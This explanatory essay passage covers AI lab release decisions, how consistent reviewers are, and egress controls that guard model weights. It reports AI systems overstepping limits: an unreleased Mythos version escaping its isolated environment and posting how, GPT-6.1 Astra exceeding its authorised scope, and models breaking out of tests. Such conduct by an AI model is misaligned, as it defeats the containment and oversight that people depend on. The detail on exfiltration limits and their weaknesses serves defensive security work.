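The main argument for withholding is that a lab can reverse the decision later. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to open weights because developers lose control over their use. Özcan and colleagues accept the premise, but instead of keeping everything closed, they propose tiers in which a developer opens a model further only when credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable. They also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety, because developers may learn that a model was too dangerous only after people have misused it.

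Withholding also gives defenders time, though not much. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The delay is valuable if defenders can use it to repair the most important software, but it may achieve very little against a danger that can't be patched.

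### The case against it

Withholding a model makes a lab's claims about it harder to check. Outsiders can query a hosted model, but they can't inspect its internals or be sure that it will be the same next week. If the lab offers no access at all, they have to rely on what it says. A commentary in Mint notes that Anthropic built Mythos, tested it and stood to gain if people believed it was extraordinary. The commentary still treated the warning as credible, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined Project Glasswing. Google's participation is useful evidence, but few outsiders were in a position to provide such evidence.

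Publishing the weights would also have left some things hidden. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" models come without their training data or code, so nobody can reproduce them. Researchers can retrain such a model and study its internal workings, which is valuable for safety research, but they may be unable to tell why it behaves as it does.

The second objection is that whoever controls access has the power to decide which organisations may defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Shortly before the release of Fable 5, about 200 had access to Mythos Preview, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). A small hospital outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it gets no help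 with software that only the hospital uses.

Access can also be a business advantage. The commentary in Mint noted that Anthropic would eventually charge participants five times as much for Mythos as for Opus. The price has since fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens, so this worry is less pressing. Axios reports a broader worry from critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, who say that scrutiny of open-weight models could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Supporters of open models see it as a strength that no single company can control who uses them. Amodei objects to the same property, so the disagreement is largely over whether misuse by strangers or control by a few companies is the greater danger.

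### Models that stay inside

A lab that withholds a model from the public usually continues to use it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release, and said that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Even so, outsiders could not use or test the model that its staff were using.

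This could become more common. In November 2026 Axios reported growing concern among employees of Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and even whether to continue training new ones. If companies keep their best models internal, a few of them could pull further ahead of everyone else, and the public could know less about what the models can do.

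Keeping a model internal also does not contain everything it might do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. During internal use, an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped its isolated test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites, as The Decoder recounts from the system card. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That decision protected the public from one use of the model, but any employee who gave it a task still faced the same problem.

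## How reliable is reviewers' judgement?

A lab rarely knows how much harm an artefact would do, so it relies on its reviewers' estimates when choosing between full release, secrecy and the options in between. One way to test the reviewers' reliability is to give the same artefact to different reviewers and compare their decisions. Frequent disagreement would mean that the outcome depends partly on who reviewed the artefact, though agreement wouldn't prove the reviewers right.

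### A simulated panel

In early March 2019, a few weeks after withholding the full version of GPT-2, OpenAI hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Groups considered hypothetical breakthroughs in generating video, in automatically finding flaws in software, and in conversation and reading comprehension. They had to decide whether to publish the company's research paper, code, training data and trained model. One of the Partnership's working groups ran the same simulation at a meeting.

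The participants raised many of the same considerations, including how likely and serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and how long defenders would need to prepare. They doubted that a review could do more than delay the spread of a result, because another lab might publish something similar within months or a few years. Several pointed out that news of a large project can leak, which may force a company to decide before it is ready.

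In a short survey after the exercise, 20 researchers disagreed about what to do in general. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific and don't give the size of each group. They also don't report what the panels decided, so we can't tell from the exercise how often two panels would reach different verdicts on the same artefact.

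Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in the same year that most such disagreements come from a few specific beliefs. A reviewer who expects a rival to publish anyway will see little point in withholding a model. One who expects much more dangerous systems soon may want a strict review now, as practice, even for a fairly harmless model. Two reviewers can therefore agree on how dangerous a model is and still vote differently.

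### The same papers, reviewed twice

In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs measured how often review committees disagree by sending 10% of submissions to two independent committees, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, compared the results for 882 papers and found that the two committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

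Ethics flags were even less consistent. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers they should flag.

These flags are few and cover every kind of ethical problem, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous releases. But reviewers of dangerous releases also have to pick out a few unusual cases from many ordinary ones, and the NeurIPS committees were bad at this in general. When they chose the best papers for prominent presentation, one committee picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

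Reviewers also raise many false alarms. NeurIPS reported that in 2022 reviewers flagged 81 papers in its datasets and benchmarks track, and that ethics reviewers found no apparent problem in 50 of them.

Reviewers on one panel read each other's comments and discuss the paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate opinions. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

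### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use as a model for flu in humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. It recommended publishing them without the details that would enable others to make a strain that spreads between mammals.

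In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It questioned the authors, consulted flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further changes. The US health secretary accepted this advice in April.

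The majority thought that nobody could use the revised papers to do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* relays an account in which Fouchier made clear in his revision that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The majority also had new information from the field suggesting that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to hold back useful findings.

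By contrast, the six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper showed that his viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, which is known to be highly dangerous to humans. They doubted that surveillance programmes could use the mutations soon, and feared that officials would look for the laboratory mutations and overlook others emerging in nature.

The reversal alone isn't a sign of bad judgement, since both the papers and the evidence had changed. The split vote is more worrying. Eighteen experts with the same manuscript and briefings disagreed about whether the altered virus was both dangerous and airborne, which is a question of fact. If a specialist board couldn't agree on this after two days, a lab's reviewers are unlikely to do better when they have an afternoon to assess a new model.

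The board could change its advice only because it had started with the more cautious option.

### Five labs and one harmful release

One panel's mistake matters more when several labs can release the same artefact. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the term *unilateralist's curse* for a problem that arises when several people can each take an action alone and all of them want what is best for everyone. The action will happen too often, because it happens if even the person with the most favourable estimate of its value decides to go ahead.

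Suppose five labs have each measured the same viral mutations as the researcher with the binding model, and each is considering whether to publish its table. The true value of publishing is −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. The labs can't see this value, so each makes an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lab publishes if its estimate is above zero.

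1. A lab publishes by mistake if its error is greater than 1. The chance of this is 16%.
2. The chance that a given lab holds back is therefore 84%, and the chance that all five do is 0.84⁵, or about 42%.
3. The chance that at least one lab publishes is the remaining 58%.

If the five labs took a majority vote instead, at least three of them would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of publication would fall to 3%.

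The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. Suppose the true value of publishing is +1, and a single lab requires five independent reviewers to approve. If each reviewer approves with a probability of 84%, all five approve only 42% of the time, and the lab blocks a useful release the other 58%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

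| Rule | Chance of a harmful release (value −1) | Chance of a useful release (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One lab or reviewer decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can release | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority of five decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |
| Any one of five can release, but each requires an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |

The last row shows what labs could do without consulting each other. A lab that is the only one willing to publish has probably overestimated the benefit, so each lab can require a bigger margin before publishing. The best margin grows with the number of labs. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that it is 0.54 for two labs and 1 for four if values and errors both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In practice, a lab may not know how many others have the same result.

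All these figures assume the errors are independent. If all five labs believe the same false claim, for example that nobody outside a large institute could make the virus, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote won't correct the error. Voting also requires the labs to discuss the artefact, and merely learning that it exists may be part of the danger.

Scientists have occasionally coordinated anyway. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing the work.

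Bostrom and colleagues concede, against their own principle, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone.

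Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse happened to push them in the right direction, whereas modern science rewards people for being original and first. There is a further reason to side with them on dangerous artefacts, because a lab can still publish what it wrongly withheld. The 58% in the second example is therefore usually a less serious error than the 58% in the first.

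### Reviews that protect the company

Everyone in the model above is trying to do what is best for the world. A company's reviewers may also want to protect its products and reputation, so they can have reasons to block a paper that poses no danger to the public.

Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that it mainly considered the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the risk. The following year, Google added a review of "sensitive topics". According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The dozens of other topics included the oil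 industry, China, and bias in Google's own services.

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. In one, a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests YouTube videos, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarization. The published version instead described how they can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors removed all references to Google products.

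Another paper showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Reviewers checking for misuse might have asked whether the paper would help someone extract private information. Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails with the researchers, who eventually removed a passage on how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law but kept the finding itself.

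Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, said that blocking research on grounds unrelated to high-quality peer review would lead to "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. That month, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had defended the company's handling of another paper, by Timnit Gebru and others, on the risks of language models. He said that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to address them, and that Google was improving its review process because too many checks and balances can become cumbersome. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

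In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Managers held back some papers for up to six months and refused to publish others (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic". One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing its transformer paper now (Márquez, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

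Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also withheld findings that made Google's models look weak, as well as research on weaknesses in the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

The work on OpenAI's models shows how hard it is to judge such a decision from outside. According to ITdaily, DeepMind's reason was that it did not want to appear hostile. Giving a competitor time to fix flaws in its models would be a good safety reason for a delay, but in either case the public would see no paper for the first few months.

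In WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only broadened the economic research team's scope.

Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, and neither Google policy claimed to be only about safety. The internal page on sensitive topics mentions reputational and legal issues. But a company that already reviews its papers for commercial reasons can easily describe a refusal as a safety decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures for restricting publication, so that labs can't use the possibility of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

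### Written criteria and outside reviewers

Written criteria are popular, but there is little evidence that they make reviewers more consistent. The researchers in the 2019 survey disagreed about whether to restrict publication, but they agreed that any restrictions should follow shared standards across the field instead of each organisation designing its own. NeurIPS adopted a written code of ethics for 2023 and updated its guidelines for reviewers. The share of papers flagged for ethics review then fell from 4.37% to 3.77%, according to NeurIPS (2023). The drop could mean that reviewers raised fewer false alarms or that they missed more real problems.

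The H5N1 board had written criteria as well. Its members supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a serious near-term risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Members on both sides of the 12–6 vote argued in these terms. The criteria kept them focused on the right question, but gave them no way to predict what the virus would do.

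Outside reviewers can contribute expertise, independence or both. In 2021 the language-processing conference NAACL set up a committee of researchers who study the effects of technology on society, and gave it the papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. The organisers acknowledged in their report that they could not catch every problem. One weakness of this design is that the specialists see only what ordinary reviewers flag. Since the two sets of NeurIPS committees flagged mostly different papers, a lab that uses specialists should probably also have them check a random sample of unflagged work.

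METR's work on gpt-oss is the best evidence for using independent reviewers. It improved OpenAI's tests, although METR did not judge the release. An outside reviewer with no stake in Google's products would also have had less reason to ask for a positive tone.

### Recorded reasons

The H5N1 board published the reasoning of both the majority and the minority, so readers can see exactly where they disagreed and what evidence might settle it. The reasons for the changes to Google's recommendation paper became public only because someone shared the internal correspondence with Reuters. Publishing reasons makes it easier for others to notice when they are bad or unrelated to safety, but these cases don't prove that reviewers judge better when they have to write their reasons down.

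A record can also preserve a concern when the reviewers change. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced papers that reviewers at the conference ICLR had flagged on ethical grounds and that reappeared in public after being rejected or withdrawn. Of the 446 papers they found, 83% either showed no change related to the concern (217) or changed mainly in how the authors discussed it (153). Only 76 had changes in the research or in how the authors handled it, such as removing identifying details or restricting access to data.

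Nishi and colleagues closely examined 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise the paper's score, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Some authors may have been right to ignore the flag, since many flags are false alarms. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so the 83% may understate the effect of ethics review.

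Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially declare earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without seeing the previous reviews. They have not tested this, but it might help. If a paper flagged by one committee has only about a 13% chance of being flagged by another, as the NeurIPS experiment suggests, an author who ignores a valid concern can expect the next panel to overlook it.

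### Appeals and earlier review

The H5N1 case is the closest example here to a successful appeal. The researchers disagreed with the restrictions, supplied new data and got a second hearing. This one case shows that a board can change its mind when it has better information, but not that its second decision was right.

An appeal without new information mostly gives the author a second chance to get approval by luck. In the five-lab example, a single reviewer approves the harmful table 16% of the time. If the author can appeal a refusal to another reviewer who makes independent errors, the chance of approval rises to 29%. The NeurIPS experiment had a similar effect. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which raised the acceptance rate for papers in the experiment from about 23% to 34%.

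Appeals also tend to be against refusals, because an author whose paper is refused has a reason to complain, while the people an approved paper might harm don't know about it. A lab could require new evidence for any appeal and also let a dissenting reviewer appeal an approval, with the release on hold until the appeal is decided.

Many of the 2019 participants preferred to intervene before there was anything to appeal, as did the H5N1 board and Nishi and colleagues. At the design stage, a researcher can still change what data to collect or how to store it. The evidence for early review comes mostly from people who have seen late reviews fail, and early reviewers know less about what the project will produce. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that this problem is especially difficult in AI, where much research develops general capabilities with many possible uses. The binding model would have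 been one of the easier cases, because a reviewer who read the researcher's plan could have asked where she would keep the table, before she copied it to her home computer.

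## How does egress blocking work, and what can it hold back?

The researcher with the binding model copied her training table home before anyone had reviewed it. Egress controls can act when someone tries to make such a copy. Each control checks a different property of the transfer, so one may stop a file that another lets through.

| Control | What it checks | Possible result | Cost to researchers |
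|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted destinations | Where the data are going | The connection opens or fails | Waiting for someone to approve each new address |
| Limit on outbound data rate | How much data leaves in a given time | Traffic slows or stops, or an alarm goes off | Large legitimate transfers take longer or need an exception |
| Data-loss prevention | What the file or message contains | The transfer goes through, stops, or triggers a report | Some harmless transfers get stuck, and the company reads more of what staff send |
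| Ban on removable media | Whether someone has attached a storage device | The computer refuses to write to it | Finding another way to move files, for example from laboratory instruments |
| Isolated network | Nothing, since there is no outside connection | No transfer over the network | Bringing in software, data and updates by hand |

### Lists of permitted destinations

A lab can let its computers connect to any outside address except those it has banned, or it can block every connection except those it has approved. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the stricter rule, called "deny by default", for its research systems. OpenAI keeps the list of approved addresses short by using private links, which connect its machines to a supplier's service without opening a route to the public internet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had adopted deny by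 default for internal systems as part of a wider effort to tighten security.

This control works equally well on files of any size. If the researcher tries to copy her folder to a private storage account that is not on the list, the connection fails, and both the 4-megabyte table and the 20 gigabytes of weights stay in the lab.

Egress blocking is difficult because researchers need the internet, and many sites that offer downloads also accept uploads. A lab that lets staff download open models from a public repository has to block uploads to it separately, for example by sending all requests through a server that only passes on downloads. Staff request more exceptions with every new project, and somebody has to judge each one. In its 2025 account of its own security, Anthropic still listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as unfinished work.

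A list also depends on the equipment that enforces it. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, the company changed its network boundaries so that a single compromised workload could no longer open a route to the internet or to internal networks, as SecurityWeek reported in August. But in September a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in OpenAI's DNS configuration, so the new boundaries evidently did not close every route.

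### Limits on how fast data can leave

A rate limit makes use of the size of the file. The time needed to remove an artefact is

time = size / unnoticed rate

where the *unnoticed rate* is the most data per day that someone can move out without the lab noticing and stopping it. Suppose this is 1 gigabyte a day, a figure chosen only for illustration. The third column below gives the resulting times. The last column turns the formula around. It assumes that the lab may need 90 days to discover an intruder, and gives the highest rate at which the transfer would still take that long.

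| Artefact | Size | Time at 1 GB a day | Highest safe rate if discovery takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 TB | 1,000 days | 11 GB a day |
| Small model | 60 GB | 60 days | 670 MB a day |
| Dataset | 50 MB | 72 minutes | 560 kB a day |
| Description of a method | 50 kB | About 4 seconds | 560 bytes a day |

The large model is fairly easy to protect, because a limit of 11 gigabytes a day leaves room for a good deal of ordinary work. To protect the dataset equally well, the lab would have to limit all outbound traffic to 560 kilobytes a day, which is less than many single photographs. To protect the method, it would have to limit traffic to one short email a day. No research group could work under such a limit, so rate limits protect large weights but do little for small artefacts. They would protect the binding model's weights but not its training table, because at 1 gigabyte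 a day the weights would take 20 days to leave and the table about six minutes.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, states the same assumption explicitly. It relies on a cap built into the hardware only where the model is much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave, and it requires other controls where the model is not.

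An alarm fails if nobody recognises that traffic is unusual, but a physical cap still holds if every other defence has failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The unnoticed rate in the formula therefore can't be higher than the cap.

Two details can make the real time much shorter than the formula suggests. One is that the file can be compressed. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the weights of various language models contain. They found 2 to 10 times less than the stored size implies, depending on the model and the number format, so in theory a file could shrink to as little as a tenth of its size without changing the weights. A cautious lab would therefore assume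 that its 1-terabyte model could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and expect 100 days instead of 1,000.

The protection a rate limit gives also depends on how many places the lab keeps the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that a rate limit is effective only if it covers every outgoing connection of every location that stores the model. Labs keep backups, and they run popular models in several data centres. Five sites that each allow 1 gigabyte a day together allow 5 gigabytes a day, and a sixth site with no limit makes the other five limits nearly worthless.

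### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced egress limits for the machines that hold model weights. If the amount of data leaving those machines looks abnormal, security systems can block the traffic. The limits were among more than 100 new security controls. Most of these followed established practice at other companies, but Anthropic called the egress limits more unusual and experimental.

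Anthropic described these controls as "preliminary" and promised in its announcement to keep improving them. It expected to lower the limits over time, until they could delay even an attacker who had already broken into its systems. The wording implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025, and the description gives no figure for them.

Anthropic also reported that setting limits made it easier to detect and respond to problems, because its staff first had to find out which data were leaving its internal systems, by what route, and why. This benefit is plausible for any organisation, since a security team can hardly recognise strange traffic if it doesn't know what the normal traffic is for. It may also come long before the limits are tight enough to stop a theft.

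The controls belong to a security standard for protecting model weights, while Anthropic protects its other secrets through a broader programme. The standard is meant to defend against attackers such as criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excludes states that specifically target the company, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

### Serving customers through a narrow connection

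A lab that sells access to its model sends out text all day, so a tight upload limit meant to secure the model's weights would also hold up customers' answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, is a detailed early treatment of this problem.

The essay's central quantity is the ratio of a model's size to all the text it will ever send out. Its author argued that this ratio may be favourable for a lab's best model, because if customers wanted vastly more text than the model had read in training, the lab would do better to spend the money on training a better one. The model might therefore write roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights, although the author was very unsure and allowed that the total could be a few orders of magnitude larger.

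A model with a trillion weights can fill one terabyte. If it writes a trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, the plain text takes up 4 terabytes. An egress limit high enough to let all that text out could also let the weights out.

Redwood Research proposed compressing the answers. The lab puts its best model in an inner data centre and a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, both there and in an outer centre. The weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one will write, so the inner centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer centre reconstructs the full answer for the customer. In the essay's optimistic case, this takes a tenth of a bit per token, which shrinks the trillion tokens to about 12.5 gigabytes, an eightieth of the model's size.

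With a hundred times as many tokens, though, even the compressed answers would total 1.25 terabytes, which is again larger than the model. Whether the scheme works depends on how much text a model produces, which labs know but outsiders mostly don't. It also works better for a lab's strongest model than for its cheap, heavily used ones.

There are other ways to save bandwidth. Customers' questions travel inward, so they don't count against a limit on outgoing data. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on machines next to the data centre. If a model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning first. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes furthest, with a weaker model writing all the text that customers receive. The weaker model would put questions to the most capable model, which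 would answer in a few bits, or just one for a yes or no.

Redwood Research also described a way to make it harder to steal a model slowly. The order of many parts inside a neural network does not affect its answers, so a lab can shuffle them regularly. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle would not fit together without further work.

The author, who disclaimed expertise in security, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply ensure that nobody removes the weights without physically entering the data centre, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These are one person's guesses from 2024, but they seem about right for a method that looks sound in theory and that Anthropic still called preliminary a year later. The author also notes that upload limits would not stop an intruder from secretly running the model inside the lab's own data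 centre.

### Data-loss prevention and its false alarms

Of these controls, only data-loss prevention examines what a file contains, so in principle it is the best suited to catching a small, dangerous table. The simplest rule compares a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the fingerprints of files the lab has registered as restricted. This rule almost never raises a false alarm, but someone has to register the file first, and register it again whenever a number in it is corrected.

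Broader rules match patterns, and the more kinds of dangerous material they can match, the more harmless material they tend to flag. A rule for the binding model might flag any column of mutations next to a column of measurements. That would catch a corrected version of the researcher's table, but also a large share of the harmless tables in any virology department. A trained classifier could also flag text that resembles her four-sentence note on the training trick, but it would presumably flag many other notes about training too.

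Most internet traffic is encrypted, so egress-blocking software has to read files on the employee's computer or on a server that decrypts the traffic. Both methods let the company read a lot of private correspondence, which staff may reasonably resent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, lists such software as one of several techniques for preventing data theft. Others include checking that traffic matches its declared format, comparing its volume and type with what is normal, and regularly testing whether data can get out. NIST's guidance gives no error rates for these techniques, so the figures in the following example are invented.

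Suppose a lab makes a million outgoing transfers a year, of which ten are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful transfers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest.

1. The filter catches 9.5 of the ten harmful transfers on average.
2. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000 false alerts.
3. Of roughly 5,010 alerts, 9.5 are real, or about one in 530.

An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alert needs about 1,250 hours a year, most of a full-time job, and sees a real case every five or six weeks. By then the analyst has dismissed hundreds of harmless tables in a row and may well dismiss the real case too.

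A million transfers is also a low estimate. A lab with 1,000 employees reaches it in a year if each sends four files or messages per working day. With 100 million transfers and the same ten harmful ones, the filter would produce half a million false alerts, and about one alert in 53,000 would be real.

The share of alerts that are real depends mainly on the false alarm rate. If that rate fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, one alert in 54 would be real. Catching all ten harmful transfers without reducing false alarms would barely help, because only about one alert in 500 would be real. Labs can usually lower the false alarm rate by making the rules less sensitive, but then they miss more harmful transfers. If the less sensitive filter caught only 60% of them, the analyst would have just over 500 alerts a year to read, and four of the ten harmful files would leave without an alert.

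The lab also has to decide whether the software should hold flagged files until an analyst reviews them or only report them. Holding every flagged file would interrupt about 5,000 legitimate transfers a year, and researchers will press for exceptions. If the software only reports them, a harmful file will already have left by the time the analyst opens the alert. That may be enough to find out who sent a customer list to the wrong address, but it is much less useful for a table of dangerous mutations, because nobody can take it back.

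A more promising approach is to inspect fewer transfers. Suppose the lab keeps its restricted files in a few folders, and 2,000 transfers leave those folders each year, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Applying the same filter only to these transfers would produce about ten false alerts and between seven and eight real ones, few enough for one person to read carefully. But the two harmful transfers that start elsewhere would go unchecked, and someone has to decide correctly which files belong in the folders. For the binding model, someone would have to recognise that the table is dangerous when the researcher creates it, well before she thinks about publishing.

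### Bans on removable media

The controls above apply only to networks. Copying the 1-terabyte model from the earlier example to a portable drive at 100 megabytes a second would take less than three hours, compared with 1,000 days over the restricted connection. A network rate limit therefore gives little protection if the machine holding the weights also accepts such drives.

Labs can set their computers to refuse all external storage, or to accept only encrypted drives that the company has issued and can trace. The setting depends on the type of device, not the file, so it treats a holiday photograph and the binding model's table alike. This is a small inconvenience for people who work only with software, but it may be a bigger one in a biology lab, where people often use memory sticks to copy results from measuring instruments. The researcher may have received some of her 40,000 measurements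 this way.

The strictest proposals apply the ban to whole rooms as well as computers. Thiergart and colleagues would allow no wireless devices, cameras or microphones in areas where people can reach protected information. This is one of the few technical measures that address short descriptions of methods, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Redwood Research imagined a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. This might be tolerable in a building that few people need to enter, but it would be hard to run an ordinary research office that way.

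Physical drives also have a legitimate use in such a system. When a lab has to move more data than its rate limit allows, Thiergart and colleagues would have it carry the data on encrypted media under guard. The rule then bans only unapproved drives.

### Isolated networks

An isolated or *air-gapped* network has no connection to any outside network. A file that nobody is using is easy to isolate, since the lab can lock the disk in a safe. Model weights are harder to isolate. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that a lab has to decrypt and deploy them before anyone can use them, and that this need for constant availability distinguishes them from other valuable software.

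Thiergart and colleagues propose running the lab's research and its internal use of models on a network with no external connections. Within that network, enclosed areas hold the machines that work directly with the most sensitive weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each area, and only code that staff have tested and signed may run there. The design is mainly for a lab that has largely automated its own research and earns more from that research than from customers, so it partly avoids the problem of serving the public from an isolated machine.

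The rules would considerably restrict how labs work. Each enclosed area has to fit inside one facility, and no network may directly connect it to another. Labs that train a single model across several sites need the machines to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be impossible under their rules. They speculate that couriers could instead carry the updates between sites once a day. Data from outside must also wait in a separate area for automated screening and human review. This first draft is meant to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributing does not imply endorsement.

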